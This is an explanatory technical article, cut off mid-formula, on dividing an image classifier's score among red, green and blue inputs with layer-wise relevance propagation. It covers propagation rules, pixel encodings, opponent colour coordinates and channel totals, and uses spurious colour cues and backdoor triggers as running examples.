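# Attributing concept-based predictions in image classifiers to colour channels by relevance propagation

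## Colour channels, concept vectors and relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's output by dividing one output number, such as an image classifier's score for the class "zero", among the network's inputs. For a colour image, the inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so adding up the shares for each colour shows how much of the score LRP attributes to that colour. The same procedure can be applied to a concept inside the network, such as "blue tint", instead of a class.

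Analysts use such explanations to find classifiers that give right answers for bad reasons, which often involve colour. However, few studies report a concept's relevance separately by colour. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) describes the main one, an experiment with coloured digits.

As a simplified version of that experiment, suppose a network learns to tell apart the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of small white-on-black images. One in five of the training images of a zero shows a blue digit, and all other digits stay white. The network can recognise every zero by its shape and some zeros also by their colour. It is hard to tell from its accuracy on ordinary test images which of the two it uses.

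### How a colour image enters a network

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, one for each colour. An MNIST digit measures 28 by 28 pixels, so its colour version has 2,352 numbers. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) writes each number as $x_{ijk}$, where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ gives the colour.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel has the values (0, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, a white pixel has (1, 1, 1) and a pure blue pixel has (0, 0, 1). Tinting a white stroke blue therefore lowers the red and green values and leaves the blue value unchanged, which makes colour relevance harder to interpret. The choice of scale also varies. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends rescaling numerical inputs to a mean of zero and a variance of one. After this rescaling, black usually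 has negative values, and zero represents a shade between black and white.

The network processes these numbers in layers. A layer consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a set of inputs and computes one output number from them with the help of adjustable parameters, which training sets. The output of a neuron for a given image is its activation. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, the neurons of the first layers each cover only a small patch of the image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights for each colour, 27 in all, and computes

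$$z = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_{k} w_{ijk}\,x_{ijk},$$

where the sums run over the pixels of the patch and the three colours, and $b$ is a constant. Usually the network then replaces negative results by zero. The filter applies the same weights at every position of the image, and its results form a new grid, the feature map. One feature map may respond to edges and another to corners.

A filter can respond to colour as well. For example, a filter that covers a single pixel, with a weight of 1 for blue and −0.5 each for red and green, gives 0 for black, 0 for white and 1 for pure blue, so its feature map marks the blue strokes but not the white ones. As the formula shows, every filter adds its red, green and blue terms into one number. After the first layer, the network therefore no longer has separate red, green and blue grids, and any statement about colour channels requires tracing the result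 back to the input.

Anders and colleagues trained small networks on coloured digits. Each network has two convolutional layers, followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood, and then two layers in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer. The last layer gives ten scores, one per digit, and the network predicts the digit with the highest score.

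The word "channel" has two meanings in this literature. *Machine learning with neural networks* uses it for the three colours of the input. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) also uses it for the grids inside the network, often 256 or 512 in a deep layer, and calls the whole stack a "feature map". A paper that reports relevance "per channel" may therefore have nothing to do with colour. Here, a colour channel is one of the three input grids, and a feature map is the output of one filter.

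### Concepts as directions in a layer

The classifier in the example has an output for "zero" but not for "blue". If it uses blueness, its activations must contain that information. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to find it without retraining the network.

The analyst first collects two sets of images, one that shows the concept and one that does not. For "blue tint" these could be blue zeros and white zeros. The activations of one chosen layer are recorded for each image and treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept side. Moving the activations of a white zero along the CAV makes them more like those of a blue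 zero, at least as measured by the linear classifier.

The vector depends heavily on the choice of images. Kim and colleagues often used random photographs as the second set. If the first set were blue zeros and the second were random images, the vector would encode the shape of a zero as well as its colour. For their digits, Anders and colleagues took both sets from the same class, so the main difference between the sets is the tint.

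A CAV by itself only shows that the layer contains the concept. Whether the class score depends on it is a separate matter, and Kim and colleagues measure this with a derivative. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that computes the score of class $k$ from these activations, and let $v_C$ be the CAV of concept $C$, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

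$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C.$$

It is positive if a very small step along the CAV raises the score. The TCAV score (the letters stand for "testing with CAVs") is the share of images of the class for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of all images with the label $k$. If a step towards "blue" raised the score for "zero" in 900 of 1,000 zeros, the TCAV score would be 0.9. Only the sign counts, so 900 tiny increases give the same result as 900 large ones.

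Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if the images are random. To rule out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In their tests on two widely used image classifiers, the concept "red" mattered for fire engines. They also found that linear classifiers could separate colours with high accuracy at every depth of the network, whereas objects and people became separable mainly in the later layers. Colour is therefore easy to find, but this alone does not mean that a class score depends on it.

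Even a significant score doesn't show what else the prediction depends on. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) illustrate this in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* with the extreme case of a model that reports whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no features is present. Someone who knows all but one of these features can still only guess the output.

The TCAV score is also limited for questions of colour, because it is one number for a whole class and contains no information on the pixels or colour values behind it. The network might detect the concept "blue tint" from high blue values, low red and green values, or the contrast between them, and the score would be the same.

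### Dividing a score among the inputs

Relevance propagation fills this gap by working backwards from a score to the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out to find how much each pixel of a single image contributes to the classifier's output, a contribution it calls relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

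Attributing a linear model's score to its inputs is simple because the score is already a sum with one term per input. Suppose the score is three times a single pixel's blue value minus twice its red value. If blue is 1 and red is 0.25, blue contributes +3 and red contributes −0.5, so the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

The layers of a deep network cut off negative values and repeatedly mix their inputs, so the network is not such a sum, and LRP divides the score one layer at a time. The network first processes the image normally. The score then becomes the relevance of the output neuron, which is distributed among the neurons that fed it. Each of those neurons adds up the portions it receives and divides the total among its own inputs, until the procedure reaches the pixels. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* notes that this can be done for any possible output, including classes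 the network did not predict. Replacing the later layers with a concept's linear classifier gives what one may call a concept predictor, and the same procedure then divides the concept's score.

The principle behind all this is conservation. No relevance appears or disappears on the way, so the total is the same in every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}.$$

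Here $f(x)$ is the score, $R_d^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the input. Anders and colleagues compare the principle to the laws of electrical circuits, where as much current leaves a junction as enters it. For a colour image, the last sum has one term for each colour value of each pixel. Grouping these terms by colour gives totals for red, green and blue that also add up to the score. Many published heatmaps instead show only the sum of the three values at each pixel, which gives the location of the relevance but not its colour. Anders and colleagues kept the colour channels separate when they compared relevance maps of coloured digits, because the experiment was about colour.

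As Bach and colleagues stress, many ways of dividing the score satisfy conservation, and some of them make little sense. In the example with two inputs, one could also divide the score of 2.5 in proportion to the sizes of the two terms, ignoring their signs. Blue would then receive about 2.14 and red about 0.36. These still add up to 2.5, but red now appears as evidence for the class although it lowered the score. Each layer therefore needs further rules for dividing relevance, and the totals for the colours depend on these rules.

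Another difficulty remains even with the sensible division, because the colour with the largest share of the score need not be the one that changed the score. If the pixel were white, with blue and red both at 1, the score would be 3 − 2 = 1. The tint raises the score to 2.5 by changing red's share from −2 to −0.5, while blue's share stays at 3.

### Spurious cues and backdoors

The blue tint is an artefact, a feature of some training images that is unrelated to the task. It is also a spurious cue, because it occurs only on zeros and so correlates with a label. A model that relies on such a cue is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. An investigation in 1907 found that the horse was responding to the body language of the person questioning it.

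Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list colour casts among the simple signals that image classifiers often rely on. They explain that this fault tends to go unnoticed because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue, so accuracy stays high until the model is given images from elsewhere. They cite networks that appeared to detect cancer but had picked up the staining patterns of particular laboratories. Anders and colleagues describe a similar problem in a collection of skin photographs, where colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles, so a model that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer.

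A cue in the data does not always produce a Clever Hans predictor. Some of the digit networks that Anders and colleagues trained made little use of the colour. It is also not always obvious whether a cue is spurious, because that depends on what one expects the model to do and on knowledge of the field. Most people, for example, would accept red as a fair indication of a fire engine.

A backdoor looks similar to a spurious cue but works differently. An attacker adds a trigger to images of other classes and changes their labels to the class that the trigger should produce. In the digit example, the attacker would colour some ones, twos and threes blue and label them all "zero". The shape of these digits conflicts with the assigned label, so the network can learn the label "zero" only from their colour, which has to outweigh the shape. A blue zero in the original example is still a zero, so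 its shape would be enough for a correct answer and the colour merely helps. Anders and colleagues therefore expect a spurious cue to influence the model much less than a backdoor trigger does, and to be harder to detect.

They tested the second expectation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels as the artefact. To create a spurious cue, they put the patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in one version of the data. To create a backdoor, they put it on a tenth of all images in another version and relabelled these as aeroplanes. They then applied Tran, Li and Madry's method for detecting backdoors, which searches the activations of a class for outliers. It ranked every image with the backdoor above every clean one, but its ranking for the spurious cue was barely better than chance. Both networks had accuracies below 50 per cent on clean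 images, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models, but the contrast is about as large as it could be. It also fits the explanation above, since a relabelled frog stands out among aeroplanes in a way that an aeroplane with a grey patch does not.

Researchers call data "poisoned" in both situations. Anders and colleagues use the word for the spurious cue, for the backdoor, and for test sets that they coloured themselves to measure a model's dependence on the tint. Delzer and Bender use it for data sets into which they built a misleading correlation for an experiment. The term need not imply an attacker, so it helps to check which kind of poisoning an author means.

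To investigate whether a classifier uses a particular colour, an analyst can use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to calculate the total relevance of the red, green and blue channels, either for a class score or for the score of a concept such as "blue tint". A large total for the blue channel does not necessarily mean that the model responds to blueness, because a white stroke contains just as much blue as a blue one.

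## How relevance is divided among red, green and blue

Because the first layer mixes the colours, LRP separates them only at its last step. The rules for the later layers determine how much relevance arrives at each filter of the first layer. Another rule then splits the relevance of each filter output among the red, green and blue values under the filter. If $R_j$ is the relevance of filter output $j$, and $s_{cj}$ is the fraction of it that goes to values of colour $c$, that colour receives

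$$T_c = \sum_j s_{cj}\,R_j$$

in total. The fractions depend on the propagation rule, on the numbers that stand for black and white, and on the choice of red, green and blue as the coordinates of colour. Examples with a single pixel are enough to show all three effects, since the arithmetic is the same for a filter with 27 weights.

### Propagation rules

Let $x_i$ be the inputs of a neuron $j$, where $i$ now counts all inputs regardless of position and colour, and let $w_{ij}$ be their weights. The product $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the neuron. The plain rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

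$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

The earlier model's score is three times the blue value minus twice the red value, and this rule sensibly assigns a relevance of +3 to blue and −0.5 to red.

The plain rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 10 and −9.9 and a relevance of 1, the inputs would receive 100 and −99. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

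$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j .$$

Here $b_j$ is the neuron's constant. Relevance is now conserved only approximately, because $\varepsilon$ absorbs a little of it and the constant takes a share that no pixel receives.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the epsilon rule has a simple meaning in networks that only replace negative results by zero. If one applies it in every layer, the relevance of an input equals its value times the slope of the score with respect to that input:

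$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is because a ReLU neuron either passes its summed input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the ratio of output to input is 1 or 0, the same as the slope. In a colour image, a red value of zero therefore never receives any relevance, however strongly the network reacts to red.

Slopes in deep networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel. According to Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, the plain and epsilon rules work well for shallow networks but produce overly complex maps for deep ones when applied throughout. Two other rules counter this by favouring positive weights. Anders and colleagues give the gamma rule as their example of a propagation rule:

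$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^{+})}\,R_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their version of the denominator also includes the neuron's constant. With $\gamma = 0$ the gamma rule is the plain rule, and larger values of $\gamma$ shrink the influence of negative weights.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial, write it as

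$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{x_i w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{-}} \right) R_j , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0,$$

where $w_{ij}^{-}$ is the negative part of the weight. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive weights count. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the rule hands out twice the relevance as positive shares and takes the surplus back as negative ones. The tutorial recommends the second setting when an analyst needs negative relevance or finds the maps too diffuse. Kohlbrenner and colleagues put a plus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign for the same rule.

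The alpha-beta formula presupposes inputs that are zero or positive. Hidden layers satisfy this condition if the layer before them replaces negative results by zero, but pixels may have negative values after rescaling. The bounded-input rule, or $z^{\mathcal B}$, takes their range into account:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j , \qquad q_{ij} = w_{ij}^{+}(x_i - l_i) + w_{ij}^{-}(x_i - h_i),$$

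where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that input $i$ can have. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived it for the first layer of image classifiers, on the assumption that $l_i \le 0 \le h_i$. They write $q_{ij}$ with the brackets multiplied out, which gives the same result.

An input with a positive weight contributes according to how far it is above its minimum, and an input with a negative weight according to how far it is below its maximum. Neither distance can be negative, so each input's share of $R_j$ is either zero or has the same sign as $R_j$.

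Two simpler rules for the first layer ignore the pixel values. The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share, and the $w^2$ rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

The following table shows the rules applied to the model with the score $3B - 2R$, where blue is 1 and red is 0.25, so the score is 2.5. The value of $\varepsilon$ is far larger than usual to make its effect visible.

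| Rule | Blue | Red | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2.50 | −0.42 | 2.08 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.73 | −0.23 | 2.50 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 5.00 | −2.50 | 2.50 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 1 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| $w^2$ | 1.73 | 0.77 | 2.50 |
| Flat | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

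All rules except epsilon conserve the score exactly, but the relevance assigned to red ranges from −2.50 to +1.25 depending on the rule. It is positive under the bounded-input rule because red has a negative weight, and its value of 0.25 lowers the score less than a value of 1 would.

In practice, analysts combine the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a common pattern that uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and the flat or bounded-input rule at the input. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) presents the program Zennit, which has a similar built-in combination that uses the bounded-input rule for the first convolutional layer and the gamma rule for the others.

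Pooling layers also need a rule. Bach and colleagues send all relevance to the most active neuron in each neighbourhood, while the 2017 tutorial recommends dividing it in proportion to the activations. The choice of rule affects colour only indirectly, through which filter outputs receive relevance.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested combinations of propagation rules on photographs whose objects people had marked with boxes. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the relevant object's box, and reported that combinations located objects better than a single rule for all layers. This test is useful for heatmaps, but it does not show whether a rule divides relevance correctly among the colours of a pixel.

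### One blue pixel under two rules

The single-pixel filter for blue strokes, a simple detector for blueness, can illustrate how much the choice of rule matters. Its output is

$$f = B - \tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 G,$$

which is 0 for every grey and 1 for the pure blue pixel (0, 0, 1). How much of this 1 is due to the blue channel?

Under the plain rule, blue contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$ and red and green each contribute $-\tfrac12 \times 0 = 0$, so blue receives all the relevance.

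For the bounded-input rule with bounds of 0 and 1, the numerator for blue is $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. For red and green it is $-\tfrac12 \times (0 - 1) = \tfrac12$ each. The three numerators add up to 2, so blue receives 50 per cent of the relevance and red and green receive 25 per cent each.

Both answers correctly describe the same detector, because they compare the blue pixel with different colours. The plain rule in effect compares it with black, whose values are all zero. Only the blue value differs between black and pure blue, so the blue channel gets all the relevance.

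The bounded-input rule starts from the colour with the lowest possible score, which for this detector is yellow (1, 1, 0), with a score of −1. Montavon and colleagues (2015) derive the rule by drawing a straight line from this colour to the actual pixel and finding the point where the neuron's output reaches zero. For a blue pixel, this point is halfway along the line, at the medium grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The blue value contributes $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ to the rise in score from grey to blue, and red and green contribute $-\tfrac12 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ each. These contributions match the formula's shares of 50 per cent for blue and 25 per cent each for red and green.

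They call this comparison point a root point and want it to lack the object but otherwise stay close to the original image. In their illustration, the root point for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with the building blurred. For a blue digit whose colour may be influencing the prediction, the natural root point would be the same digit in white. A blue pixel has the same blue value as a white one but lower red and green values, so red and green would each get 50 per cent of the relevance and blue would get none. Neither the plain rule on a scale from 0 to 1 nor the bounded-input rule makes this comparison.

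Zennit requires the user to supply the bounds, and its example code uses −3 and 3 for all three colours. As the bounds widen beyond the real range of the pixels, the shares depend less on the pixel's colour and more on the sizes of the weights. For the pale blue pixel (0.5, 0.5, 1), blue receives 67 per cent of the relevance with bounds of 0 and 1, 57 per cent with bounds of −1 and 2, and 50 per cent, its share of the absolute weights, with very wide bounds.

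### The choice of zero

The plain rule compares a pixel with whatever colour has the value zero, and this colour depends on the input encoding. Suppose the pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Black is now −1, zero is a medium grey, and the pure blue pixel has the values (−1, −1, 1). To keep the detector's output the same for every colour, one has to halve the weights:

$$f = \tfrac12 B' - \tfrac14 R' - \tfrac14 G'.$$

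The primes mark the new values. For the blue pixel, blue contributes $\tfrac12$ and red and green contribute $\tfrac14$ each, so the score is still 1. But the plain rule now gives blue 50 per cent and the other two colours 25 per cent each, which previously required the bounded-input rule.

Other encodings give different divisions. In a 2015 experiment with digits, Montavon and colleagues coded black as −0.5 and white as 1.5, which makes zero a dark grey. In another experiment, described below, black was −1 and white was 0. The table applies these scales to the blue pixel, with shares listed in the order red, green, blue.

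| Black and white | Colour at zero | Plain rule | Bounded-input rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | black | 0 / 0 / 100% | 25 / 25 / 50% |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | dark grey | 12.5 / 12.5 / 75% | 25 / 25 / 50% |
| −1 and 1 | medium grey | 25 / 25 / 50% | 25 / 25 / 50% |
| −1 and 0 | white | 50 / 50 / 0% | 25 / 25 / 50% |

Under the plain rule, blue's share falls from 100 per cent to zero, although the pixel's colour and the detector's output are the same in every row. The bounded-input rule is stable because it uses only the distances from the lowest and highest values, which move together with the scale. This holds only if the analyst updates the bounds when the scale changes.

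Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem on a trained network. They took a classifier for MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second one for values from −1 to 0. The weights stayed the same. To cancel the shift $m$ of the inputs, they changed only the constants of the first layer:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m .$$

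Both networks therefore compute the same outputs for corresponding images, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent, and have the same slopes with respect to the pixels. However, the maps from LRP and from multiplying the slope by the input differed between the two networks. This is because under the formula $R_i = x_i\,\partial f / \partial x_i$, a pixel with the value zero receives no relevance. The black background has this value on the scale from 0 to 1, and the white strokes have it on the scale from −1 to 0.

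Kindermans and colleagues also exploited this weakness. By adding a fixed pattern of checkered boxes to every input and adjusting the constants, they made the pattern appear in the explanation of a digit without changing any prediction. In the same way, someone could raise or lower the red total at will by adding a constant to all red values and correcting the first layer for it.

The experiment used grey digits, so it doesn't measure the effect on colour totals. But the mechanism is purely arithmetic and applies to each colour separately.

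The blueness detector is a mild case because its weights add up to zero, so shifting all colours equally leaves its constant unchanged. For a detector that outputs the blue value, a shift also moves relevance between the pixels and the constant. On the scale from 0 to 1, a pure blue pixel receives the whole score of 1. If the scale is shifted so that white is zero, the pixel's blue value is zero and the constant accounts for the entire score.

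A change of units alone has no such effect, because doubling all values and halving the weights leaves every contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a property called affine scale invariance, under which a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or units. In its example, the explanation for a model that uses temperature should be the same whether the input is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The plain rule meets this requirement for units but not for the zero point.

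Subtracting the mean of the training data, a common step before training, partly removes the ambiguity. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the subtraction cancels any constant shift. But the mean then becomes the comparison colour. If training images are mostly reddish, zero is a reddish shade, and a neutral grey pixel differs from it in all three colour channels. A tint in one in five images of a class also shifts the mean slightly.

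The flat rule avoids the problem because it doesn't use the pixel values, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues count among its advantages. But it is useless for questions of colour. Every filter has equally many weights for each colour, so the flat rule always gives each colour exactly one third of the relevance. The $w^2$ rule is a little better because the shares differ between filters, but each filter still divides its relevance the same way for a blue pixel as for a white one.

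Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey additive attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the results. For colour totals, this means reporting at least the rule for the first layer, the values of black and white in each colour channel, and any bounds, because a statement such as "blue received 60 per cent of the relevance" has no definite meaning without them.

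### Colour coordinates

Even with a fixed rule and encoding, dividing relevance among red, green and blue assumes that these are the right parts to divide a colour into. For example, a detector with the output $R - G$ gives 0.2 for an orange-brown pixel with the values (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). The plain rule assigns relevance of +0.8 to red, −0.6 to green and 0 to blue.

The detector only measures whether a pixel is more red than green. Dividing the relevance between the red and green channels makes it look as if there is strong evidence for the detector's feature and almost equally strong evidence against it. If the input included the difference between red and green as one of its coordinates, that coordinate would receive the whole 0.2 and nothing would count against the feature.

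Such coordinates are already used in practice. *Effects of the retina-inspired light intensity encoding on color discrimination performance* (2026) evaluates colours on a plane with a red–green axis and a yellow–blue axis, taken from the classical theory of opponent colours. *HVI* (2025), a paper on brightening dark photographs, points out that brightness and colour both depend strongly on all three RGB values, so a small disturbance in them changes both. It also describes the YCbCr system, which has one axis for brightness and two for colour but does not separate them completely.

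A simple version has brightness $s$, a red–green axis $u$ and a yellow–blue axis $v$:

$$s = \frac{R+G+B}{3}, \qquad u = R - G, \qquad v = \frac{R+G}{2} - B .$$

The orange-brown pixel has $s = 0.5$, $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.6$. One can recover the original values without loss:

$$R = s + \frac{u}{2} + \frac{v}{3}, \qquad G = s - \frac{u}{2} + \frac{v}{3}, \qquad B = s - \frac{2v}{3}.$$

The network doesn't have to be retrained to obtain relevance for these coordinates. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, add a step in front of the network that converts the new coordinates back into the original inputs. The predictions stay the same, and LRP can continue through the extra step. If $M$ is the matrix that turns the original values $x$ into new coordinates $y$, the relevance of coordinate $k$ is

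$$R_k = y_k \sum_i (M^{-1})_{ik}\,\frac{R_i}{x_i}.$$

In the example, the ratios $R_i / x_i$ are 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue. Brightness receives $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$ and the yellow–blue axis receives $0.6 \times (\tfrac13 - \tfrac13) = 0$. The red–green axis receives $0.2 \times (\tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = 0.2$, which is the full output.

Vielhaben and colleagues developed the method for sound and other signals, where the value at a single moment means little to a person. They convert relevance from points in time to frequencies. In one experiment, they added noise to recordings of the spoken digit zero but not to those of other digits, which is closely comparable to the blue tint. The trained network classified 98 per cent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The relevance over time showed this only weakly, in the silent parts before and after the word. After the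 conversion, this network's relevance was concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

They also applied the method to a network that classifies heartbeats and found that for 44 per cent of the test recordings the most relevant component was the mean of the signal, which cardiologists do not look for. The brightness of an image could play a similar role in a colour classifier. The method works for any invertible linear transformation, but they did not test it on colour images, and no version for colour appears to have been published.

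Opponent coordinates would solve part of the encoding problem. All greys have $u = 0$ and $v = 0$, so the choice of which grey has the value zero does not affect these axes. The blueness detector $B - \tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 G$ is $-v$. Applied directly to a detector written in the new coordinates, the plain rule would assign 100 per cent of the detector's output to the yellow–blue axis in all four encodings of the previous table.

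Converting a finished relevance map is less reliable, because the formula divides by $x_i$. On the scale from 0 to 1, a pure blue pixel has red and green values of zero, so the ratio for each is 0/0, which Vielhaben and colleagues define as 0. The conversion then misses that the detector also responds to low red and green values. It gives two thirds of the relevance to the yellow–blue axis and one third to brightness, although the detector ignores brightness. Coloured digits on a black background contain many such zeros. An analyst can avoid the problem by combining the conversion with the first layer's weights before applying LRP.

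The choice of coordinates is also not unique. A detector that outputs the red value gives 0.8 for the orange-brown pixel. In a system with the axes $R - G$, $G$ and $B$, the red value is the sum of the first two coordinates, so $R - G$ receives a relevance of 0.2 and $G$ receives 0.6. In a system with the axes $R - G$, $R$ and $B$, $R$ receives all 0.8 and $R - G$ receives nothing. The relevance of an axis therefore depends on the other axes in the system.

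The method doesn't extend directly to hue and saturation. *Effects of the retina-inspired light intensity encoding on color discrimination performance* gives formulas in which hue depends on which of the three colour values is largest, so a matrix cannot compute it. Hue is also an angle, so two nearly identical reds can have hues of 1 and 359 degrees. A linear division of relevance cannot treat this jump sensibly.

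### Channel totals

Most colour images reach a network as red, green and blue, and most analyses stay with these coordinates. A channel total adds up the relevance of one colour over all pixels. With $R_{pc}$ for the relevance of colour $c$ at pixel $p$, the signed and absolute totals are

$$T_c = \sum_p R_{pc}, \qquad A_c = \sum_p |R_{pc}| .$$

The three signed totals add up to the score, apart from any relevance that the constants and $\varepsilon$ absorb. The absolute totals usually add up to more. In the single-pixel example with the detector $R - G$, the signed totals are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.2, while the absolute totals add up to 1.4.

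Cancellation between colours causes the difference between 0.2 and 1.4, but cancellation can also occur within a colour channel. For example, a filter might respond to edges by subtracting the red value of one pixel from that of its neighbour. If the values are 0.9 and 0.7, the plain rule gives the pixels +0.9 and −0.7, so the signed red total is 0.2 and the absolute total is 1.6. The small signed total is easy to mistake for a sign that the filter barely uses red, even though red is the only colour it uses.

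Taking absolute values before summing doesn't undo all cancellation, because each value $R_{pc}$ is already a sum over all the filters that cover the pixel, and positive and negative portions from different filters may have cancelled in that sum. Absolute totals also rise with noise, because small random values of either sign add up instead of cancelling.

A third option is to count only positive relevance, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues do when they measure how much of it falls on an object. For the orange-brown pixel, red would then have 0.8 and green 0, although the detector depends equally on both.

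Percentages can also be misleading. If the relevance is 0.8 for red, −0.6 for green and 0 for blue, the signed sum is 0.2, so red's share is 400 per cent and green's is −300 per cent. Relative to the sum of absolute values, the shares are 57 and 43 per cent. When the signed sum is close to zero, small changes in the image can make signed percentages arbitrarily large.

The bounded-input rule seems to avoid these difficulties, since it produces no negative values if the relevance arriving at the first layer is positive. For the same pixel and bounds of 0 and 1, it gives 0.13 to red and 0.07 to green, so the signed and absolute sums are both 0.2. Green now receives positive relevance because its value is below the maximum, but the totals no longer show that more green would have lowered the output. Ancona and colleagues criticise deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind the rule, for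 assuming that the input contains no evidence against the output, which was not true in their own tasks.

The usual heatmap discards the colours. Montavon and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that a colour image strictly produces three heatmaps, one per colour channel, which they add together because they are interested in pixels rather than colours. The 2017 tutorial describes this as pooling relevance over groups of inputs. Adding the heatmaps is reasonable for finding the object a classifier responds to. But after the summation, the orange-brown pixel has a relevance of 0.2, just like a pixel where blue contributes 0.2 and the other colours nothing. A pixel with +0.8 for red and −0.8 for green would look irrelevant. The three values can't be recovered from their sum, so an analyst has to save them before drawing the heatmap.

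Channel totals keep the colours apart but discard position, which makes them sensitive to the size and brightness of whatever the image shows. For example, if a network multiplies the blue value of each stroke pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01, a thin white digit of 80 pixels has a blue total of 0.8 and a thick one of 160 pixels has 1.6. If the thick digit is grey, with values of 0.5 instead of 1, its total drops to 0.8. If the thin digit is pure blue instead of white, its blue total remains 0.8, half that of the thick white digit.

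The background can affect the totals even more, because each background pixel can contribute to them if black has the value −1. A digit that covers 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image leaves 684 background pixels. Dividing the totals by the score removes some of the influence of size but doesn't separate the strokes' contribution from the background's.

A total for a tinted image is therefore informative only when compared with totals for clean images. The best comparison is the same image without the tint, since the shape and area are identical. For the model with the score $3B - 2R$, this comparison shows that the tint raised the score entirely by reducing red, although the tinted image alone would suggest that blue matters most.

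For a linear model and the plain rule, this comparison also removes the dependence on the encoding. The change in the relevance of a colour is

$$\Delta R_c = w_c\,(x_c^{\text{tinted}} - x_c^{\text{clean}}),$$

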